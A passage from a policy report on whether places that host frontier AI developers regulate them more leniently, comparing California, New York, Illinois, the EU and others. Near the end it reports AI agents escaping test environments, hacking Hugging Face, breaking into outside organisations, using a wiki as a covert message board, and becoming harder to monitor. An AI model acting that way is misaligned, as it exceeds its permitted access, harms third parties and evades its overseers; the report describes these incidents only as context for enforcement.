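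Interviewees cited agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They cited ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 and influence over academics in ten. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the Stiglerian prediction that home developers would seek regulation for their own benefit.

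Parts of this account fit SB 1047 well. The interviewees described companies steering policymakers towards rules for particular uses, which became Newsom's preferred approach. They also described trade associations creating an impression of industry consensus, which one person called by far the biggest channel of influence. The industry was not fully united on SB 1047, and Anthropic's letter probably made the bill easier to defend. After the veto, Newsom asked several academics to help design new rules. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. This looks like influence through academics, but the group Li helped to lead later recommended disclosure and incident reporting.

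The study provides only thin and now dated evidence about California. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly for convenience, interviewed nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and concentrated on federal policy. They measured what experts believed about influence, and most of those experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study also leaves a gap in the evidence on the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, since the researchers note that companies can gain influence by investing in legislators' districts but that none of their interviews covered this. The only appeals to local loyalty that interviewees described came from Europe, where lobbyists asked for favourable treatment of national companies.

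*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal requests for input about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. The study covers neither private meetings nor state legislatures, so it doesn't show that companies lack influence, but it does suggest that their influence rests on something other than the expertise they put in writing.

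Political spending is an obvious alternative explanation, and the companies have spent much more in California since the veto. In August 2025 Meta put $20 million into a new political fund for the state's elections. The same month Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a national fund with more than $100 million, which named California among its first targets. American law bars foreign companies from spending on elections, so this kind of influence favours American firms. It does not depend on being based in California, since a developer in Texas could pay for the same advertisements in Los Angeles.

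### SB 53

Wiener's second attempt became law on 29 September 2025. It kept the subject of SB 1047 and dropped most of what developers had fought.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
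| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No equivalent rule |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Operators of computing clusters | Identify large customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
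| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Anthropic became the first large developer to endorse the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta hadn't supported it, but both responded mildly once it was law. Several trade associations opposed it to the end, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

SB 53 refutes the crudest version of the hypothesis, that a host won't regulate its own developers. It also counts against prediction 2, that rules soften as home developers grow. Between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, OpenAI's valuation rose from about $157 billion to about $500 billion, and California went from having no frontier safety law to having one. SB 53 is far softer than SB 1047, so a comparison of the two bills would favor the prediction. But SB 1047 never became law, and a prediction about rules has to be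 tested against the rules that exist.

The interpretation more favorable to the hypothesis is that a host passes what its home developers will accept. The table partly supports this. The expensive duties disappeared, and those that remained resemble what the leading developers already did voluntarily. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, since this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic's endorsement is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with a sincere concern about safety.

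"Accept" can mean almost anything here. Most Californian developers would have preferred a federal law or none, and they got a state law with fines. If their mild reaction afterwards counts as acceptance, then nearly any law that companies can tolerate confirms the theory, including the AI Act, which Mistral's chief executive called perfectly manageable. The claim would be informative only if it named in advance a provision that home developers could veto. The best candidate from California so far is liability for failures of care, which was at the centre of the fight in 2024 and which legislators did not restore in 2025.

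SB 53 also passed easily partly because of EU law. The EU's duties for AI models had begun to apply eight weeks before Newsom signed the bill, so the largest developers were already writing safety frameworks to meet them. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, or a comparable agreement with the federal government. Companies that already had to do this work for the EU had less reason to oppose a Californian law that required much the same.

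## What other jurisdictions show

Prediction 1 was that jurisdictions where more frontier AI developers are based have weaker rules. The EU and California are a poor test because the hypothesis was devised to explain them. Eight other governments provide a further check.

The table below counts only home developers with at least one model on Epoch AI's list. A jurisdiction fits the explanation if it has home developers and no binding rules for their models, or binding rules and no home developers.

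| Jurisdiction | Home developers | Binding frontier rules, December 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | Yes, since August 2023, for generative AI offered to the public | No |
| South Korea | 0, but several smaller developers | Yes, since January 2026, for models from 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 0, but Google DeepMind's main base | None | No |
| Canada | 0, but one smaller developer, Cohere | None; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | No |
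| Japan | 0 | None; a 2025 law has no penalties | No |
| New York | 0 | RAISE Act, enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois | 0 | SB 315, enacted; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes |
| US federal government | 7 | None; a voluntary accord | Yes |

A yes-or-no coding hides a lot, and some of these rows would change under a different but reasonable definition.

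### China

China has had binding rules for longer than the EU. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, four months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for illegal content that their models produce, and must obtain their training data lawfully. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. China has since added rules for particular uses, such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes this as a "small steps" approach.

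The burden of China's rules falls almost entirely on Chinese developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. The EU is in the opposite position, and China appears to fit the explanation least well of the jurisdictions in the table.

China's rules constrain developers more than anything in SB 53 does, whatever the state's reasons for them, because a developer can't launch without satisfying the state. One objection is that these aren't really frontier rules. They have no computation threshold, so they treat a small company's chatbot much like the largest model in the country, and they mostly concern content and social stability. If only duties about catastrophic harm counted, China would probably be classed as lightly regulated.

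A better objection is that the mechanism may not operate in China. Stigler's version depends on votes and campaign money, and China has no competitive national elections. Lindblom's version applies to governments that can't order companies to invest and so have to keep them content. China's government controls the large banks, and it showed that it would accept big losses at a leading home company when it stopped the payments company Ant from listing on the stock market in 2020. A Chinese developer's threat to leave would not be very convincing.

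Even so, hosting developers seems to have affected the content of the rules. The April 2023 draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final text, three months later, called only for effective measures to improve the data. It also dropped a schedule of fines and exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Companies had commented on the draft before these changes, but a government that wants to catch up with the United States has reasons to be lenient with its developers even without lobbying. The University of Turku also mentions that enforcement against counterfeit AI services protected DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

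So China fits the weak form's claim about softer content but contradicts its claim about the likelihood of having rules. Limiting the hypothesis to democracies would remove the contradiction, and that limit is defensible. But China is the only country besides the United States with more than one developer on Epoch AI's list, so excluding it would leave only one country as evidence of how large hosts behave.

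### South Korea, Britain, Canada and Japan

None of these four countries has a home developer by the table's definition, and only South Korea has binding rules. A lack of home developers is therefore not enough to produce regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the industry or deals with particular uses of AI, but developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks over the model's life and set up a system for handling incidents. LG, Naver and SK Telecom train large models, but none is known to have used close to that much compute. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country. As prediction 3 leads one to expect, the strictest duties fall on foreign companies, and the threshold excludes local ones.

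South Korea isn't strong support for the explanation, however. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for OpenAI or Google, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If "binding" required a penalty large enough to change a developer's behaviour, South Korea would count among the cases that don't fit. It may also have adopted the 10^26 threshold simply because that was already the usual American figure.

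Japan and South Korea are both rich democracies that want a national AI industry, and neither has a developer on the list. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate and give guidance, but it sets no fine for ignoring them. The location of frontier developers can't explain why the two countries chose different rules.

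Canada came closer to passing a law. Its government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when a political crisis over the prime minister led to the prorogation of Parliament, which ends all unfinished business. Cohere, in Toronto, is a serious developer, though it has no model on Epoch AI's list. The bill died because of the crisis, not because Canada held back to protect Cohere as France did to protect Mistral.

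Britain is the hardest country to classify because it hosts Google DeepMind, one of the most important developers in the world, whose parent company is American. Britain has no rules for frontier developers, which fits the hypothesis if developers are counted by where their researchers work, but not if they are counted by headquarters. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It still hadn't done so by December 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement with the companies. Hosting DeepMind may have contributed to that. But this report had already counted the other countries' developers by headquarters, and changing the rule for the one country where that helps the hypothesis would bias the comparison.

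All four countries could also have held back for fear that developers would withdraw their products, since each accounts for no more than about 4% of world GDP. But New York's economy is roughly the size of Canada's, and Illinois's is smaller than South Korea's. Belonging to a larger market probably protects the two states. It would make less sense for a developer to withdraw from New York while still serving New Jersey than to withdraw from Canada.

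### New York

Other American states are the closest comparison with California. They all share the US Constitution, a federal government and a party system, and the same companies lobby all of them.

The pattern across all fifty states runs against the hypothesis. California, which hosts nearly every American frontier developer, has a frontier AI law, while only two of the other 49 states had one by July 2026. Texas and Florida, which have larger economies than Illinois, had not passed one. Most legislatures may have paid little attention to companies based elsewhere. If so, hosting developers makes regulation more likely, because it puts the subject on the agenda. New York and Illinois seem to support the hypothesis mainly because a table of places with laws omits the many places with neither laws nor developers.

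New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 in much the same ways as SB 1047 had been. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation, whether or not they had any revenue.

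The industry fought New York's RAISE Act hard. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending in the state on bills of this kind. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had also opposed SB 1047, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI rules in New York that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Even Anthropic had reservations. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was unclear in places and "represents a real risk to smaller companies", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

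In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of New York's RAISE Act with California's. Lapowsky reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had read the governor's changes. The proposal would remove the ban on releasing dangerous models, cap fines at $1 million, and apply most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lapowsky's sources said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

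One of them guessed that Leading the Future, a political fund financed partly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had frightened Governor Hochul. The fund had just launched an advertisement against Alex Bores, who wrote the bill and was running for Congress. A spokesperson said that donations have no effect on Hochul's decisions. The bill's supporters also had money, and Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

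Legislators regained some of what they had lost. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a law based on California's text, with several additions. The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, keeps the $500 million revenue test and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law is therefore a little stricter than California's but much weaker than the bill the legislature passed.

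In New York, as in California, the legislature passed a strict bill, the industry campaigned against it, and the governor insisted on something close to SB 53, though only California's governor had frontier developers to protect. This counts against prediction 4, that home firms' lobbying moves lawmakers more than foreign firms' lobbying, because companies based elsewhere won concessions in New York about as large as the ones they had won at home. It also fits the idea that governors are more cautious than legislators, for which California had been the only evidence, but New York's governor was cautious without hosting frontier developers.

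There are two objections to this. First, Hochul may have had local jobs in mind, since New York has a large technology industry, including big offices of Californian companies. Second, New York may have copied California's outcome. SB 53 already existed, which gave a governor who wants one standard for the whole country a reason to copy it that Newsom didn't have in 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version of New York's law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they welcomed having similar rules in two large states. The law required little extra work from them, since California's SB 53 already required most of the same work.

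### Illinois

Illinois has no developer on Epoch AI's list, and it passed the strictest of the three state laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue, and its framework and transparency duties closely resemble California's. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. The main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed.

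The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good or the model is safe. A developer with a vague framework would therefore find the audit easy to pass.

Outside evaluation is still the only case in which three legislatures considered roughly the same duty, and CSIS traced what happened to it in each state. California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included it, but it met fierce opposition and was absent from the signed text. Illinois kept it. If developers' location decided the outcome, New York should have kept it as well.

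The developers' positions explain the difference better. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Trade associations, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed audit standards. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

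Because two of the three leading developers endorsed the law, its passage doesn't show whether developers can block a law, only that the trade associations couldn't block this one without those two. OpenAI's endorsement also didn't mean that it welcomed every kind of rule. Earlier that year it backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability even for catastrophes that killed a hundred people, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Legal experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. According to the bill's official summary, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could meet the conditions for protection simply by agreeing to follow the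 EU's safety requirements.

OpenAI was open about what it hoped to gain from SB 315. One of its policy staff told an Illinois Senate committee in April that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to satisfy all three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would have to comply with their laws whatever the other 47 states did.

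The effect of place also can't be separated from the effect of timing. Illinois acted last, after Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public, and the bill's House sponsor mentioned Mythos at the signing. California might have kept its audit clause too if it had voted in the summer of 2026.

### The US federal government

The United States has seven home developers and no binding federal statute on frontier models, as the hypothesis predicts. But Congress also declined to protect those developers from state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). Both Californian senators voted to remove it. Some senators were defending states' powers or child safety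 laws, not thinking about frontier models, but a Congress that put home developers first would have kept the ban.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws were "onerous". The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop New York from finalising the RAISE Act or Illinois from passing SB 315. At the Illinois signing, Governor Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". That is a claim about lobbying, and it would be just as true if the companies were based abroad.

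According to CSIS, after Anthropic developed Mythos, the White House considered requiring a government review before the most capable models could be released. The June 2026 order made the review voluntary, as the weak form of the explanation would predict. But on 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This order was binding on a US developer and presumably expensive for it, which shows that the federal government was willing to restrict its own companies when it saw a threat to national security.

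On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Reuters reported in early December that the six had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The subject is nearly the same as in Illinois. The federal version arrives a year earlier, but no court can enforce it.

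Congress has meanwhile moved towards the states' approach. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required independent audits of large developers and, in exchange, suspended state laws on model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the suspension covered only laws that specifically regulate model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan backed a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the draft's audits and incident reports and sets heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set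 national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House.

By early December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, written by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model, which goes beyond anything in SB 1047 or the AI Act. Because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, Schiff's bill is only modest evidence that hosting the developers hasn't made California's members of Congress the most reluctant to regulate them.

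### The tally

Four of the eight jurisdictions fit the explanation and four don't. If each had a 50% chance of fitting, regardless of where developers are based, at least four would fit 64% of the time.

The score also depends on the definitions. Counting DeepMind as British makes it five out of eight, and also treating China's rules as content rules makes it six. A score of six or more would happen by chance about one time in seven. A critic could instead leave out New York and Illinois because the leading developers supported the final laws, and then only two of six jurisdictions would fit. None of these choices is unreasonable, so none of the scores should be given much weight.

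The hypothesis fits the three largest markets better. The EU is home to one frontier developer and China to three, and both have binding rules. The United States has seven developers and no federal statute. But if only one of three places lacks binding rules, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the place with the most developers, even if the two are unrelated.

Even these odds overstate the strength of the evidence, because they assume that the cases are independent. New York's governor started from California's text, and Illinois built on both. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the state laws comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, which CSIS says was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. CSIS also found that some of the same people were involved on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then helped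 lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. When governments borrow from one another like this, three similar laws may amount to only one independent decision.

Two of the four cases that fit the explanation are linked even more directly. Illinois legislated partly because Congress hadn't. The bill's Senate sponsor said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Congress's inaction is therefore counted twice, once because the US hosts frontier developers and didn't regulate them federally, and again because it helped prompt Illinois, which doesn't host them, to regulate.

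The causal claim is that the same government would have regulated differently if it had been home to more or fewer developers, and comparing different governments is only weak evidence for that. Prediction 2 is a closer test because it concerns a single jurisdiction as its home industry grows. The EU is the best place to test it because Mistral has grown much larger since the AI Act negotiations.

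## What has happened in the EU since 2024

Investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023, when EU negotiators settled the AI Act, and at more than €21 billion in September 2026. If a growing home developer makes a jurisdiction more lenient, the EU's rules for frontier models should have softened over that period. EU policy did become friendlier to business, and the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act, but not the part that covers frontier models.

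### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and Italian prime minister, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. Draghi traced much of Europe's slow growth to its weakness in digital technology and noted that American companies had developed about 70% of foundation models since 2017. He wanted simpler rules for technology companies and criticised the burden that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act place on European firms.

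If Draghi is right, Europe has few developers partly because it regulates heavily, which reverses some of the causation in the home-jurisdiction hypothesis. The AI Act can't explain the shortage in 2023, when it wasn't yet law, but older rules may have contributed.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. California's legislators also left liability for failures of care out of SB 53 that year, although California has many frontier developers and the EU has very few. The EU still has a revised product liability directive that covers software, which member states must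 apply from 9 December 2026.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted to delay both the duties on general-purpose models, due on 2 August 2025, and the high-risk duties, due in August 2026. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that there would be no pause, and the model duties took effect on schedule.

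The Commission's position on the high-risk duties changed that autumn. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, still opposed a delay in September but stressed that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready. The same month, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules but said that the Act's earlier stages had caused no major complications. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties. The proposal met half of the companies' July request, but not the half that covered Mistral's own duties.

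### Mistral and the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a provider can meet its duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Providers that sign the safety chapter also commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions, although the Act doesn't require it.

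Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and companies lobbied them and the Commission throughout. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* summarises a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, who blamed mainly American companies for attempts to weaken the text and said these companies had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on". The same groups had credited Mistral and Aleph Alpha with decisive influence in 2023. By their account, foreign companies had good access to the drafting and did not need a European start-up to lobby first.

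The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and Mistral said the same day that it would sign. OpenAI followed a day later, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Mistral had asked for a two-year pause only a week before it agreed to sign the code. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want its duties delayed and still want a clear way to meet them once they're unavoidable. Mistral also sells to European banks, manufacturers and governments, which presumably value compliance with EU law. Most of the large developers that accepted the code were American, as was the only one that rejected the whole code, so nationality doesn't predict who signed.

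### What the Digital Omnibus changed

High-risk systems include software that employers use to choose between job applicants, software that banks use to assess borrowers, and software that manufacturers build into the safety functions of products such as medical devices. The duties fall on the developers of these systems and, to a lesser extent, on their users.

| Duties | Who mostly bears them | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
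|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | European employers, banks and public bodies, and their software suppliers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Manufacturers, many of them European | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, both tiers | American developers, with Mistral and a few others | August 2025 | Unchanged |
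| Commission powers to enforce the model duties, including by fines | The same developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delays are 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the obligations on general-purpose models. The Commission gained its powers over those models on the date originally set in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office also supervises chatbots and other systems whose provider made the underlying model. Ireland's regulator, much criticized for its slowness with privacy cases, therefore can't protect the American companies headquartered in Dublin.

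Some changes in the Omnibus are permanent. The European Union extended several measures for small companies to "small mid-caps", which are companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. It replaced a strict duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only improves a machine's performance or convenience.

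The Omnibus treats machinery separately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the Omnibus, explains that the AI Act's full high-risk regime no longer applies to machinery directly. It describes the protection as "relocated", meaning that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028, and manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two.

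### Late standards or home companies

The EU delayed the duties that fall on its own industry and kept to the timetable for those that fall mostly on American firms. On its face, this fits Prediction 3, that duties on foreign firms outlast duties on home firms within the same law, and is the best evidence for the hypothesis since the AI Act became law. Stigler's argument about votes also applies much better to machinery makers than to frontier AI developers, because machinery makers employ about a million people in Germany alone, a thousand times as many as Mistral employs in total.

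The official reason, given in the Omnibus, is that harmonised standards and preparations by national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Harmonised standards are technical documents that tell a company how to meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also reports that key standards weren't available, and that both industry and member states had complained about the pace. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission missed two deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states still hadn't named an enforcement body.

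The duties on AI models had neither problem, because the code of practice had been available since July 2025 and the Commission was the only enforcer. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a timetable that July under which the Commission would get its full powers in August 2026, and the Commission kept to that timetable. A government that cared only about readiness would therefore have postponed the same duties as one that cared only about its home companies, so the dates alone can't show which motive mattered.

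Late standards are a reason to wait for the standards, but not to permanently narrow a definition or take machinery out of the full regime. Home industry's interests explain those two changes better. The EU's stated reason for moving machinery was to avoid overlapping laws, which is reasonable, but manufacturers also had a strong interest in pointing out the overlap.

The EU's treatment of Mistral, however, favors the readiness explanation. A wish to protect home developers would be a reason to lighten Mistral's duties, but readiness would not. While the Act was open for amendment, the EU could have raised the 10^25 FLOP threshold or given smaller providers in the upper tier lighter duties, but it did neither. The new relief for small mid-caps covers only companies with fewer than 750 employees, and Mistral had about 1,000.

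American companies also gained from the delay, since they sell much of the hiring and office software that European employers use. The Commission's proposal would also have given generative AI systems already on the market more time to put machine-readable marks on their output, which would have helped large American providers most. Steptoe mentions a limited exception to the transparency rules in the final text. A law written to favour European companies would have been less generous to American ones.

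Industry may have helped cause the delay that justified the relief, because companies supply many of the experts who write European standards. But committees are often slow without any motive, and Virkkunen's condition in September 2025, that the standards had to be ready, matches the reason the Commission gave two months later. Late standards are probably enough to explain the postponement, and the interests of European industry explain most of what the EU added to it. That industry consists of manufacturers, banks and software companies, so its success supports the general claim that governments look after home industries. It gives little support to the narrower claim about frontier developers, since the one large European developer asked for a delay and didn't get it.

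### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before that month as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mostly because they hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The EU also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety: how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then be fined.

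Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients. She said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none answered immediately.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

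By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it sent further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies changed afterwards, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

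Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches these cases, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's first major case could fail even if the Commission is determined to pursue it. The Commission also has few staff for the job. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 people in its AI Office worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. A group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament has complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and has asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

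The public part of this enforcement concerns American companies, but the incidents that prompted the investigation all involved American models. The focus on American companies would be suspicious if a European developer had done the same thing and heard nothing from regulators. Some of the incidents also affected European targets. For example, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. A regulator would have reason to ask about that wherever the developer was based.

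The training-data summaries allow a fairer comparison, since every provider must publish one. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Dublin research group AIAL graded the summaries it could find and gave most a C for transparency. Mistral's summaries shared some strengths and faults with the American ones. Like Anthropic, Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, while Google used one for a broad group of models. But Mistral's summaries were hard to find and left out the name of its web crawler, which the template asks for. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the group found a summary.

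The Commission had no obvious reason to pursue Mistral first, and some reason to write to Chinese providers. Nothing public suggests that it has favoured Mistral, but it hasn't yet had to make a hard decision about the company. That may change, because Mistral is building larger models. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) reports that Mistral expects its newest model to be the strongest open-weight model developed outside China. Such a model would very likely fall under the systemic-risk duties.

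### Ten times the value, the same rules

| Date | Mistral's valuation | State of the EU's frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About €2 billion | Political agreement on binding duties |
| June 2024 | About €5.8 billion | Adopted, not yet in force |
| September 2025 | About €11.7 billion | Duties apply, no fines |
| September 2026 | More than €21 billion | Duties apply, with fines |

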